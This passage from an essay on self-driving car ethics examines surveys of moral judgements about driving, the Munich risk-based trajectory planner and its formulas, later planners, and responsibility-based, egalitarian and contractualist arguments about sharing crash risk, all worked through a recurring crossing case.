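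They surveyed 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy, and gave each of them two short stories about human drivers. In one, a parent who is driving a child to school approaches a yellow light. The parent is either caring or abusive, and either stops or speeds up. The child then either gets to school on time or misses school because of a minor crash. This gives eight versions, and each participant read one of them and rated the driver's action from 1 (not at all acceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable). The average ratings by agent and deed were:

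| Driver | Stops at the light | Speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Caring parent | 7.8 | 4.6 |
| Abusive parent | 4.7 | 2.9 |

Obeying the rule raised the rating by about 2.5 points on average, and good character raised it by about 2.4. Across both stories, obeying the rule raised the rating by 2.73 points, more than twice the 1.08 points for a good outcome. Participants who leaned towards utilitarianism did not give the outcome significantly more weight than other participants did.

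Pflanzer and colleagues suggest that this agreement may point to a universal core in how people judge traffic. In *A New Test to Help Driverless Cars Make 'Moral' Decisions?*, a press release from NC State (2025), where three of them work, the philosopher Veljko Dubljević goes further and says that the findings can be generalised. The study does not support that. All the participants had studied philosophy, and only 37 of them fell into the group that favoured duties and rules, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest difference between the groups. The detailed results also come from a single story, because the other one, about taking a cat to the vet, fitted the model so poorly that the researchers left it out when they retested their hypotheses.

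Applying the model to a car is harder still. Participants knew whether the driver had crashed, but a planner has to choose before the outcome is known. Pflanzer and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that people may judge an unlucky driver as more reckless than a lucky one who took the same risk. A car also has no character, so a designer could substitute the purpose of the trip. It seems reasonable to treat an injured passenger on the way to hospital differently from a commuter who is late. But if the planner used the passenger's character, it could allow a kind person's car to pass a cyclist more closely than an unkind person's, although the danger to the cyclist would be the same.

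### Rule-following in the Ethical Roads project

The 2021 proposal that legislators enact an ethical goal function did not explain how to find out what society values. In a British project called Ethical Roads, Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023), in *Self-driving but guided by people*, tried to do so by asking people about a self-driving bus in a city. They recruited most of their survey respondents through Facebook, with a prize draw as an incentive, and analysed 1,502 usable responses. Respondents rated their agreement with 30 statements from 0 to 10. These are some of the averages:

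| Statement about the bus | Agreement |
|---|---|
| It should not break road rules to avoid holding up traffic | 7.68 |
| It should break road rules to avoid a collision | 7.32 |
| It should act to avoid a pedestrian who steps out, even if this risks injuring passengers | 6.96 |
| If it cannot avoid hitting another vehicle, it should put its passengers first | 5.23 |
| It should take more risks to make up for lost time | 3.39 |

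An average near the middle can hide disagreement. When asked about putting passengers first, a quarter of respondents chose the midpoint, and the rest were spread across both sides of it.

Reed, Houghton and colleagues also held two three-hour workshops in London with 15 people in total. Most participants insisted that the bus must obey the rules of the road. They ranked legality among the most important of eight values, although it had come out near the bottom in the survey. The researchers call this an "intriguing inconsistency" and recommend further research.

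Much of it probably comes from the questions. The workshop discussions of rule-breaking covered a late bus and an ambulance that needed to pass, but not whether the bus should break a rule to avoid hitting someone. Survey respondents also opposed breaking rules to save time. How the researchers calculated priorities in the survey matters too. They gave each statement a positive or negative weight for one or more of the eight values, so someone who wanted the bus to cross a double white line to save a pedestrian received a lower score for legality. That person may care a great deal about traffic law but think it should have an exception.

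Survey respondents tended to accept breaking the rules to let an emergency vehicle through, but most workshop participants did not want the bus to enter a crossing on a red light to make way for an ambulance. The workshop had only 15 participants, so a few different people could have changed the result. Even those who wanted strict obedience could think of exceptions. One said that the bus should not break the law, then imagined a traffic light stuck on red.

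A later British study supports this reading. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and Norfolk. Rural non-drivers in the workshops thought a self-driving car should stick to the law "unless avoiding an accident", which is consistent with both sets of answers in the Ethical Roads project.

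The workshops were mainly about the "careful and competent" standard in the Automated Vehicles Act. The share of participants who thought this a reasonable benchmark rose from 37.9 per cent before the workshops to 72.6 per cent afterwards. Many had found the phrase vague and accepted it only once the organisers explained that it meant a higher standard than the average driver's. The sample was not representative, so the percentages do not apply to the country as a whole. But the change is large enough to show that answers to a quick survey can reflect a reaction to unfamiliar wording rather than a settled view. The organisers' explanation may also have persuaded people by presenting the benchmark favourably.

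### From what people prefer to what is right

Even if every respondent were well informed, majority support for a rule would not make the rule right. That conclusion needs another premise, such as that cars should do whatever most people want, which hardly anyone accepts without limits. Most people would see a reason to overrule a majority that wanted cars to spare the rich before the poor, and German law would already overrule it.

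Still, philosophers can't dismiss people's judgements entirely, because they rely on them too. Foot, for example, started from most people's verdicts on the tram driver and the judge and looked for a principle that explains both. Other philosophers can then test that principle on new cases. Surveys can help by revealing that few people outside philosophy share a verdict, or that it changes when a researcher rewords the question. But a percentage doesn't show people's reasons. Someone might approve of sacrificing a passenger to save ten pedestrians because ten lives outweigh one, or because the passenger chose to use the car, and these reasons support different choices in the crossing case. Researchers can distinguish the two by asking experts to explain their judgements in interviews.

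Survey answers can also conflict with each other. Participants in the studies by Bonnefon and colleagues thought the utilitarian car more moral, but they did not want to buy it or have a law requiring it. A regulator who wanted to follow public opinion would need some basis other than the survey for choosing which of these answers to follow. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) cites the same findings as a reason not to draw early conclusions from public surveys.

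The best argument for consulting the public is that it makes the rules more legitimate. Self-driving cars impose risks on people who never agreed to them, and these people have a claim to a say in the rules even if experts would write better ones. The 2021 proposal for ethical goal functions therefore gives affected communities a part in writing the function, and puts a government agency in charge so that dissatisfied citizens can respond at the next election. Public acceptance also matters in practice, because a rule that causes outrage may be dropped before it saves any lives.

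This is a good reason to involve the public, but it supports using a fair procedure more than adopting the most popular survey answer. In a legitimate procedure, people hear the arguments, know that their decision will bind them, and can change it later. An online questionnaire with a prize draw has none of these features, though it can help officials decide what to put up for discussion. Consultation also does not guarantee agreement on a formula. Reed, Houghton and colleagues conclude that opinions on many topics differ too much for people to agree on a mathematical description of how the vehicles should behave.

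A majority of respondents can also support a rule that puts risk on other people. Suppose that nine out of ten respondents travel mainly by car and one cycles, and that a proposed rule makes car occupants slightly safer by having cars pass closer to bicycles. The rule could win 90 per cent support even if every cyclist objected. Researchers could reveal the objection by reporting cyclists' answers separately, but legislators would still have to decide whether the occupants' gain justifies the extra danger to cyclists.

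## Sharing out risk among road users

A rule about how closely cars may pass a bicycle affects how a small probability of harm is shared among the cyclist, the people in the car and anyone coming the other way. It does not choose a victim, because nobody gets hurt on almost every pass. Emergencies also involve sharing out risk, but the probabilities are much larger. Engineers who adopt this "ethics of risk" want one procedure for both routine driving and emergencies, so that a car takes other people's safety into account on every journey and not only when a crash is unavoidable.

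*New Article Autonomous Driving Ethics from Trolley Problem to Ethics of Risk*, a notice from IEAI, an ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, presents the ethics of risk as an alternative to studying only moral dilemmas. Members of the same group then built a planner, which Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) describe in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*. They have released the code, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in 2023.

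### Estimating each person's risk

For every candidate trajectory, the planner estimates a risk for each road user by multiplying the probability of a collision, $p$, by the harm it would do, $H$. A neural network predicts where each road user will be, as a two-dimensional bell curve around the most likely path. The planner calculates $p$ from this curve and the shapes of the car and the other road user. Geisslinger and colleagues leave out other sources of error, such as faulty detection or imprecise steering.

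The estimate of harm starts from the change in speed that a collision between A and B would cause for A:

$$\Delta v_A = u \cdot \frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B}$$

Here $m$ is mass and $u$ is the speed of A relative to B, which depends on how fast each is moving and on the angle between their directions. Suppose a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian who is standing still. Her speed changes by 9.5 metres per second and the car's by only 0.5. A second formula converts this change into a score between 0 and 1:

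$$H = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,c_0 - c_1 \Delta v - c_{\text{area}}}}$$

Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to American crash reports, separately for people with and without a vehicle's protection. The value of $c_{\text{area}}$ depends on where the impact occurs. The score is the probability of at least a serious injury, so it does not distinguish a fatal injury from a serious one that heals. The researchers chose not to judge whether death is worse than a lifelong disability, and they ignore property damage and personal characteristics such as age and sex.

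The risk to a person changes along a trajectory. The planner uses the highest value because the chances of hitting the same person at successive moments are not independent and should not be combined as if they were.

### A threshold and four principles

The planner first sorts trajectories by whether they are acceptable. One test is a maximum acceptable risk, which a trajectory may exceed only if no better option exists. For example, if overtaking a cyclist would exceed the limit, the car stays behind. Geisslinger and colleagues think society should decide how much risk to accept in exchange for mobility, and they do not propose a figure. They suggest the safety of human driving as a first indication, although people will probably demand more from self-driving cars.

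As long as acceptable trajectories exist, the cost function adds up risk, comfort and progress. Otherwise only risk counts. The risk part combines four principles:

$$J_{\text{Risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

(The printed equation repeats $J_B$ as its last term, but the explanation that follows it calls for $J_R$.) For $n$ road users with risks $R_1$ to $R_n$, the four terms are:

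$$J_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i \qquad J_E = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} |R_i - R_j|$$

$$J_M = \left(\max_i H_i\right)^{\gamma} \qquad J_R = \sum_i r_i R_i$$

$J_B$, the Bayes principle, is the average risk. A planner that used it alone would minimise total risk, as the rule of fewest expected deaths does. $J_E$, the equality principle, is the average difference in risk between two people. It stops the planner from putting one person at very high risk to lower the total.

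The equality term can make the planner choose a trajectory that is worse for one person and better for nobody. Suppose that one trajectory gives two people a risk of 0.10 each, and another leaves the first person at 0.10 but lowers the second to 0.02. With equal weights on the two terms, the first trajectory scores 0.10 + 0 = 0.10 and the second 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.14. The planner picks the first because its score is lower. Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection to equality. A designer can avoid it by giving equality less weight or by using it only to break ties.

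The maximin principle, $J_M$, penalises the greatest harm anyone might suffer, regardless of its probability, whereas minimising the largest individual risk takes probability into account. Ignoring probability makes $J_M$ hard to balance against the other terms, because equal weights do not give the principles equal influence. If a collision has a probability of one in a million and a harm of 0.5, the risk is 0.0000005, but $J_M$ is 0.5. Geisslinger and colleagues shrink the term with an exponent $\gamma$ of at least 1, but even with $\gamma$ at 10 it is still about 2,000 times the risk.

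$J_R$ gives less weight to a risk when the person exposed to it is responsible for it. The discount $r_i$ runs from 0 to just under 1, so everyone's risk keeps some weight. It can reflect a broken traffic rule, the danger a heavy vehicle poses to others, or a driver's opportunity to avoid the collision, as in a rear-end collision. To detect a broken rule, the planner calculates everywhere a road user could physically and legally go. If a collision could occur only outside that area, the road user must have broken a rule to be there. Geisslinger and colleagues leave open how large the discount should be for each kind of violation.

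### The crossing case with shared risk

In the crossing case, braking gives the pedestrian a 0.30 risk of death, swerving left gives the cyclist 0.24, and swerving right gives the occupant 0.18 and the pedestrian 0.10. A car that minimises the largest individual risk swerves right, into the van, while one that minimises total risk swerves left, towards the cyclist. When only deaths are counted, as here, minimising the largest risk always leads to the same choice as Leben's maximin, because the person with the highest risk also has the lowest chance of survival.

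The Munich planner's formula can be applied to the same numbers. The maximin term makes no difference, because the worst possible harm is death whatever the car does. That leaves the average risk and the average difference:

| | Brake | Swerve left | Swerve right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.100 | 0.087 | 0.093 |
| Average difference between people | 0.200 | 0.153 | 0.120 |
| Sum | 0.300 | 0.240 | 0.213 |
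| Largest individual risk | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.18 |

With equal weights, the car hits the van. The last two rows are similar because, for any three people, the average risk plus the average difference equals the largest risk plus a third of the gap between the other two. In a scene with three people, a planner that weights the two principles equally will therefore usually protect whoever is in most danger.

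None of these figures accounts for the pedestrian crossing against the signal. If a planner that minimises the total gives her risk half weight for this reason, the totals become 0.15 for braking, 0.255 for swerving left and 0.23 for swerving right, so the car brakes. A much smaller discount would have the same effect, since any weight below about 0.86 on her risk switches the choice from swerving towards the cyclist to braking.

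The Munich formula gives a different result because it applies the discount to the average but not to the equality term. With $r$ at 0.5 for the pedestrian, braking scores 0.250, swerving left 0.238 and swerving right 0.197. The car picks the lowest score, so it still hits the van. No permitted value of $r$ changes this while the weights are equal. An engineer could therefore include and announce a responsibility principle that has no effect on the car's choice.

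In these figures, $J_R$ is divided by the number of road users, as in the formula for $J_B$. The printed formula for $J_R$ omits the division. Without it, the car would brake, but only because a discount of 0.5 would outweigh the pedestrian's one-third share of the average, so that a higher risk to her would lower that part of the cost. Geisslinger and colleagues say their planner never tries to increase a responsible person's risk without any benefit, so the omission is presumably a mistake.

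### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic scenes. Some scenarios came from recordings of real traffic and others were designed to be dangerous. They left out the responsibility principle, because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, and gave the other principles equal weight. They compared the planner with a "selfish" one that minimised only the car's own risk and a "standard" one that ignored risk.

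Nearly all the risks were close to zero, so the comparison focuses on the 100 highest for each group of road users. Both planners that considered risk did better than the standard one. The ethical planner exposed its own car to about the same risk as the selfish planner did, but exposed other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to considerably less. In the simulated crashes, however, total harm to vulnerable road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute to errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes. The evidence that the ethical planner protects pedestrians and cyclists therefore comes mainly from the risk estimates it was designed to minimise. According to TUM (2023), the researchers had tested the software only in simulation and planned to try it on the road in a research vehicle called EDGAR.

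*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) summarises a published criticism of the planner by Lando Kirchmair and Norbert Paulo. They object that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context, and that the principles may directly oppose each other in certain scenarios. The first objection seems to apply to the maximin term, because Rawls used maximin to choose principles for a whole society, while the planner applies it to the severity of one possible collision. The crossing case supports the second objection, since the average alone selects the cyclist and the equality term selects the van.

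People who weigh fairness against total harm also face conflicts between principles, so such a conflict is not in itself a defect. But the outcome in hard cases then depends on how the principles are weighted, and Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights to a future social consensus. Kirchmair and Paulo's later book also gives the public the final say. In *Enter Technico*, a review of the book, Hölzer (2025) reports its message as "we the people have to decide who to save".

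### Later planners

Tolksdorf and colleagues also criticize the Munich planner for estimating risk only from the car's point of view. Suppose a self-driving car overtakes a slower one through its blind spot and pulls in ahead. The self-driving car's sensors show a safe gap, but the other driver has not seen it coming and may react badly. The criticism is fair, because the planner leaves out the other driver's uncertainty. Tolksdorf and colleagues are mistaken, however, in claiming that the planner ignores differences in how badly a collision would hurt each party, since its harm formula depends on both parties' masses and on whether a person is protected by a vehicle.

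Their own planner estimates how predictable the car's planned movements are to each other road user, and can minimise the car's risk, everyone else's, or the average of the two. They compared the three settings in 683 CommonRoad scenarios of junctions, merging and motorway driving. At a T-junction, for example, the car turned before an approaching vehicle arrived when it was minimising only its own risk, but waited on the other two settings.

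Compared with the egoistic setting, the averaged one raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The altruistic setting did worst overall, because it put the car in much more danger for little extra benefit to others. This suggests that taking other people's risks into account can add little to passengers' own risk, at least in ordinary manoeuvres. However, the other vehicles did not react to the car, and Tolksdorf and colleagues set the uncertainty of those vehicles' drivers by hand, because there are hardly any models that predict it yet.

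Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, train a driving program by trial and error instead of scoring each trajectory with a fixed formula. The program learns to maximize reward while keeping an "ethical" cost below a limit. That cost reuses the Munich harm model and the Bayes, equality and maximin terms, but not the responsibility term. Because the cost is nearly always close to zero, the training replays the rare dangerous moments more often. In simulations with traffic recorded in six American cities, they report less risk than with their comparison methods. But the program was given the recorded paths that pedestrians and cyclists would actually take, with some random noise added, so it did not have to predict them. A car on the road would know far less.

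The program's ordinary reward also contains ethical choices. The program gains 25 points for arriving, loses 10 for hitting a vehicle, and loses 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, the same as for leaving the road.

*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) avoids weighted sums by extending the ranked rules of Censi and colleagues from known outcomes to risks. It proves that if a rejected trajectory is less risky under one rule, the chosen trajectory must be less risky under another rule that does not rank lower. An engineer can then trace why the car made its choice. In the crossing case, a car whose top rule protects people who would be safe if it braked would brake. The engineer could explain this choice by pointing to the extra risk that each swerve imposes on the cyclist or the occupant.

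### Should those who create a danger bear more of it?

Kauppinen's *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* gives the fullest argument for a responsibility principle. He starts from a restricted form of harm minimisation, in which small harms do not count against much graver ones. On this view, a driver should let a rockslide destroy a thousand parked cars rather than permanently damage a cyclist's arm. He argues that even this principle fails when some of the people at risk are responsible for the danger.

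In Kauppinen's main example, three students racing home from a party jump over a wall and land in front of a lorry. The driver can hit them or steer onto the footpath, where Sven is walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks it would be wrong to steer towards Sven, even though that would endanger one person instead of three, because the students took a risk and the harm should not fall on someone who had no part in it. He calls the students "liable" to the harm, meaning that they would not be wronged if it fell on them, whether or not they deserve it.

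A second example differs only in what the people causing the danger could have known. Three marathon runners follow a misleading sign off the closed route and jump over a barrier into traffic. They caused the danger as directly as the students did, but they had no way of knowing it, so Kauppinen does not think they are liable. In this case the driver should endanger the one person on the footpath rather than the three runners.

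He sets three conditions for responsibility. The person must have been in a position to know that the action might endanger someone, must have had another option that was not unreasonably burdensome, and must have acted voluntarily. Someone who runs into the road to escape a terrorist attack does not meet the second condition.

Kauppinen's examples support treating the students differently from Sven, but they don't establish how large the difference should be. He says only that, ideally, the distribution of risk should reflect each person's degree of responsibility. That standard is demanding when someone crosses an apparently empty road on red, a minor fault that can be fatal.

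Geisslinger and colleagues also argue for the principle on practical grounds, since pedestrians might step in front of self-driving cars knowing the cars will stop. A discount might discourage this, but only if pedestrians knew about it, and most people will never read a cost function. The danger of being hit is a more obvious deterrent.

### Children, honest mistakes and what sensors can know

A car can detect that a pedestrian crossed on red, but it cannot detect any of Kauppinen's three conditions in the same way. Kauppinen admits this, and thinks that cars in the near future will be unable to pick up the cues people use to tell recklessness from an honest mistake. He considers having human drivers take over where such judgements matter, but expects this would cause more accidents overall. Geisslinger and colleagues accept that a planner cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one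 running for her life, but do not see this as a reason to leave ethics out of planning.

The car can endanger someone by discounting a person's risk when it shouldn't, or by failing to discount it when it should. If it discounts the risk to a child who ran into the road, it brakes, and her risk of death is 0.30 instead of the 0.01 she would face if the car swerved towards the cyclist. If it doesn't discount the risk to a reckless adult, it swerves left, and the cyclist's risk rises from 0 to 0.24.

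An engineer might respond by using an average. If the right weight is 0.5 for a reckless pedestrian and 1 for an innocent one, the car brakes whenever the probability of recklessness exceeds about 28 per cent. But this gives each child less protection because of how adults behave at the same crossing, which is hard to reconcile with a principle about individual responsibility.

The car can protect the cyclist without assessing whether the pedestrian was reckless. Giving the pedestrian a weight of 0.86 has the same effect as giving a weight of about 1.16 to the people who would be safe if the car braked. The planner can estimate who those people are from positions and speeds. That estimate is a better basis for a crash rule than recklessness because it gives the cyclist the same protection whether the pedestrian is a child or a drunk student.

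### The occupant's share

Kauppinen also applies his principle to the person in the car. He imagines Jerry, whose well-maintained self-driving car goes out of control and must either hit Janey, who is sunbathing in a park, or take Jerry into a ravine. Jerry is not to blame, but he chose to travel in a heavy machine that he knew might endanger people and Janey did not, so by default the car should put more of the risk on him. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin object that such a user did only what other users do and was merely unlucky. Kauppinen replies that bad luck removes blame but does not make it fair to shift the harm to Janey.

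A human driver in Jerry's position might be allowed to save himself, because morality may not require people to give up their own lives. Kauppinen thinks this permission does not extend to a programmer, who is a third party with no special duty to Jerry. Because Jerry's responsibility is slight, Kauppinen suggests that the car could choose at random, with perhaps a 4/5 chance of endangering Jerry and a 1/5 chance of endangering Janey. This would reflect their shares of responsibility better than always sacrificing one of them, though a manufacturer might struggle to explain the random choice to Janey's family.

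In the crossing case, the occupant's responsibility can cancel out the pedestrian's. If the planner halves both their risks, the totals are 0.15 for braking, 0.25 for swerving left and 0.14 for swerving right, so the car swerves right and hits the van. It brakes only if the occupant's weight is above about 0.56. Kauppinen regards a careful user's responsibility as low, which suggests a weight closer to 1 and therefore braking. But if the pedestrian made an honest mistake, the occupant is the only one of the three with any liability, and under the principle the occupant should bear the risk. In either case the car does not swerve towards the cyclist, so facts the sensors cannot detect affect only the choice between braking and hitting the van.

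The user's responsibility is also harder to establish than Kauppinen's example suggests. A child in the back seat did not choose the journey, and a disabled passenger may have no reasonable alternative to a driverless taxi. Neither is liable under Kauppinen's own conditions, yet the car would treat them like Jerry unless it had information about who was inside and why they were travelling.

### Car owners and everyone else

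In *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, Berkey considers how risk is shared among groups of road users over many journeys. He expects self-driving cars to be a luxury at first, so poorer people will keep driving ordinary cars alongside them. If self-driving cars always protect their occupants, they will shift risk onto people who cannot afford them.

In one of his examples, a self-driving car on a cliff road meets a bus that has swerved into its lane. The car could drive into the cliff wall, which would give its one occupant a 10 per cent risk of death. A car that always protects its occupant would keep going instead. The bus driver would then almost certainly try to swerve back, with a 90 per cent chance of going over the edge with 31 people aboard, which means about 28 expected deaths.

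Berkey proposes that manufacturers should distribute road risks as equally as possible unless there is a compelling moral reason not to. Reducing total harm is one such reason and takes priority, so his principle avoids the levelling-down objection. He thinks the two aims rarely conflict because people don't know in advance which position they will occupy in a crash, so minimising total harm spreads the risk fairly evenly among vehicle users. Pedestrians and cyclists may be entitled to a smaller share of the risk than people in vehicles, because they create little or no danger themselves. In the crossing case, this is a reason to swerve towards the van, although total harm is slightly lower if the car swerves towards the cyclist.

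Berkey considers the reply that people who switch to safer cars deserve more of the benefit because they reduce the danger for everyone. He would accept this if everybody could afford to switch, but not while access depends on wealth. Another objection is that carmakers already sell large SUVs, which protect their occupants but put people in smaller cars at greater risk. Berkey answers that this is troubling too, and that relative safety on the road should not be for sale.

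The most serious objection is that people might buy only occupant-first self-driving cars, and that even these might make everyone safer than today. Berkey concedes that occupant-first cars would be better than no self-driving cars if those were the only options. He doubts that they are, since firms could explain to buyers that a car with fair programming is still much safer than the one they drive now. The surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues give some reason for pessimism about whether this would persuade buyers.

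Berkey concludes that every firm has a duty not to be the first to sell cars that systematically favour their occupants. Once one firm does so, he thinks it is probably permissible for the others to follow, because their restraint would no longer change how risk is distributed. Such a duty gives other road users little security, and Berkey would prefer a law. Driverless taxis may weaken the link between wealth and protection if rides become cheap, but they would not help people who walk or cycle.

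Planners that equalise risk one scene at a time can also leave people with unequal long-term risk, which is Berkey's focus. Suppose that 200 self-driving cars pass a cyclist every day, that each car passes ten cyclists, and that every pass gives the cyclist and the car's occupant the same small risk. The equality term is zero on every pass, but over the day the cyclist runs twenty times the risk of any occupant. A planner that scores only the next few seconds cannot correct this, so a regulator who wanted to limit the cyclist's total risk would have to set a stricter risk limit for each pass.

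## Justifying a manoeuvre to each person it affects

A cyclist who is passed by 200 self-driving cars a day could ask why she should accept a rule that leaves her with twenty times the risk of anyone inside them. Contractualists think that whether the rule is wrong depends on how people could answer her. In the best-known version of the theory, set out in T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), total harm matters only through what individuals could say about it on their own behalf.

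### Scanlon's test

Scanlon's test is whether anybody could reasonably reject a principle for regulating behaviour in general. He assumes that these people are well informed, are under no pressure and want to reach an agreement. The test suits self-driving cars well because their designers choose a general principle and install it in every car.

To apply the test, a designer lists the possible rules, asks what objection each person could raise to each rule, and compares the objections in pairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the theory does not need to add objections together because a reasonable person can withdraw an objection, unlike a pain, on learning that someone else has a weightier one.

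People may object to how a burden is assigned as well as to its size. Suppose one principle assigns a burden by race and another assigns the same burden at random. Someone who would be equally badly off under both can still reject the first, because it fails to respect her as a person. A pedestrian can therefore object both to the risk a car imposes on her and to the grounds for imposing it.

Scanlon relies on "generic reasons", which are based on what anyone in a given position has reason to want, rather than on individual tastes. A planner can use these more easily because it can detect that someone is on a bicycle but not how she feels about danger.

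Scanlon's cyclist knows that she is the cyclist, unlike the people in the original position, which Leben used for his crash rule. She takes other people into account because she wants to be able to justify herself to them.

### Complaints in the crossing case

Scanlon gives no formula for the strength of a complaint. A simple measure is the risk $R_i$ that a manoeuvre $a$ gives person $i$, minus the lowest risk that any available manoeuvre $b$ would give that person:

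$$\text{complaint}_i(a) = R_i(a) - \min_b R_i(b)$$

In the crossing case, the lowest available risk is 0.01 for the pedestrian and zero for the cyclist and the occupant. The complaints are:

| Manoeuvre | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Occupant | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.29 | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Swerve left, towards the cyclist | 0 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Swerve right, into the parked van | 0.09 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

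When claims compete, contractualists find the strongest complaint that any one person has against each option, then choose the option for which that complaint is weakest (Rüger, 2018, *On Ex Ante Contractualism*). The car therefore hits the van. The designer can tell the occupant that every other manoeuvre would have given somebody a complaint stronger than 0.18.

Leben's maximin rule also picks the van, but the two rules can disagree. Maximin compares the risks people face, while a complaint depends on how much the car could have reduced a person's risk. Suppose the pedestrian's risk were 0.15 whichever way the car swerved. The largest individual risk would still be 0.30 for braking, 0.24 for the other swerve and 0.18 for the van, so maximin would still choose the van. But the pedestrian's complaint against braking would shrink to 0.15, because no manoeuvre could bring her risk below 0.15.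 The strongest complaints would then be 0.15 against braking, 0.24 against the other swerve and 0.18 against the van, so the car would brake.

The result also depends on what the formula compares each risk with. If a person's complaint is the risk they face above what braking would give them, the pedestrian has no complaint against braking, while the occupant still has one of 0.18 against hitting the van, so the car brakes. One could defend this version by arguing that people are entitled not to have a danger redirected at them. Scanlon's theory allows that argument. It also allows the pedestrian's complaint to be discounted because she is responsible for the danger, and a discount of more than about 38 per cent would make the car brake. The theory therefore offers a way to argue about the crossing case, but hitting the van is the answer only on one plausible measure.

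### Prospects beforehand and outcomes afterwards

The table measures complaints by risk, before anybody knows who will die, which philosophers call the *ex ante* approach. The *ex post* approach instead measures them afterwards, by what actually happens.

The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the difference with Bob, who benefits all his life from living in a city full of cars, until a careful driver kills him as he walks his dog. Given how things turned out, Bob would have been better off if nobody had driven. His objection seems weightier than anyone's wish to get to work quickly, so a contractualist who judges by outcomes apparently must forbid driving. Before the accident, though, Bob faced only a tiny risk of death and could expect many benefits, so he could hardly have rejected driving on those terms.

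James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, presents this as a dilemma for the whole theory. If actual outcomes count, the risks that most public policies create become hard to justify. If only expected outcomes count, contractualism may recommend the same thing as ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which adds up everyone's gains and losses.

*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) defends the view that people's complaints depend on their prospects. Rüger sets out Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. The first vaccine saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of complete health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death. The third protects 999,000 children completely but is certain to fail for the other 1,000, whom the doctors can already identify.

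If we judge by outcomes, the first vaccine is best, because a dead child has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. The second and third look much alike, since about 1,000 children die either way. Frick thinks the second vaccine is best and the third is worst, and he argues for this by considering one child. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0, the first vaccine is worth 8 to her and the second is worth 9.99. The same is true of every other child, so doctors who use the second vaccine can tell each child that they acted in that child's interest. They could not say this to the 1,000 identified children if they used the third vaccine.

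The difference between the second and third vaccines has a close parallel in cars. One detection system might very rarely miss a pedestrian at random, while another might miss only people in a certain type of wheelchair. Frick's view, unlike judging by outcomes, explains why people who use that wheelchair have a much stronger complaint against the second system, even if both systems kill the same number of people.

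Rüger objects that Frick makes too much depend on what we happen to know. He imagines a villain with 26 hostages in glass boxes, one made of ordinary glass and the others of extra-heavy glass. We must choose between one shot at the ordinary box, which will kill the hostage inside, and 25 shots at the others, which will disfigure those hostages and lower their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If we can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that we should save her.

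If the boxes are instead opaque and nobody knows who is where, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box. Each hostage's expected well-being is then about 9.62 if the villain fires a single shot at that box, compared with 9.52 if the villain fires at the others. On Frick's view, we should now let the villain kill the person in the ordinary box. Rüger sees no reason why making the boxes opaque should make a difference, and he recommends an improved version of the outcome-based approach.

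In the wheelchair example, his objection means that if the manufacturer never checks whom its detector misses, everyone's prospects look the same and wheelchair users lose their special complaint. Frick can partly answer this, because he lets ignorance count only when finding out would cost more than could justifiably be required. Ignorance would therefore not excuse a company that skipped a cheap test.

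*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* suggests discounting complaints by objective risk instead of epistemic risk, which is the risk judged from someone's limited knowledge. Zeta would then presumably still have her full complaint behind painted glass, since the shot would certainly kill her, and the wheelchair users would keep theirs too. But a planner can act only on its estimates, so the proposal is more useful to an investigator who reviews the software afterwards than to the car in the half-second before a crash.

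### Choosing a rule for a fleet

Judging a manoeuvre by people's prospects does not settle when to assess those prospects. The table of complaints uses their prospects at the scene, when each person's position is already fixed. A legislator chooses years earlier, when nobody knows who will be at which crossing. If everybody has an equal chance of being in each position, Harsanyi's argument for minimising harm applies, and the car should swerve left, towards the cyclist. James describes this collapse into cost-benefit analysis.

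Judging the rules by their outcomes can also favour swerving left. In a thousand emergencies like the crossing case, a fleet that brakes kills about 300 people, one that swerves left about 260 and one that swerves right about 280. Under each rule, somebody dies who would probably have lived under another, so the strongest complaint against every rule is the loss of a life. If the number of deaths is allowed to break that tie, swerving left is again the easiest rule to justify. Contractualism favours the van only if people judge the rule once their positions are fixed but before anyone knows who will die.

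Frances Kamm's ambulance cases help explain why that moment might be the right one. Many people would accept a policy of letting ambulances speed to hospital if this saved five patients for every pedestrian it killed. Far fewer would accept a policy that forbade the driver to brake for a particular pedestrian whenever the delay would kill the five patients inside. The numbers are the same, but in the second case the driver can see the person who will die. Some contractualists respond by combining prospects and outcomes in one theory.

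A crash rule partly resembles each of the two ambulance policies. Its designers adopt it in advance for a whole population, as in the first policy, but the software applies it to a cyclist whom the sensors have already detected, as in the second. Although no driver has to look at her and refuse to brake, it is hard to see why replacing the driver with a computer should weaken her complaint.

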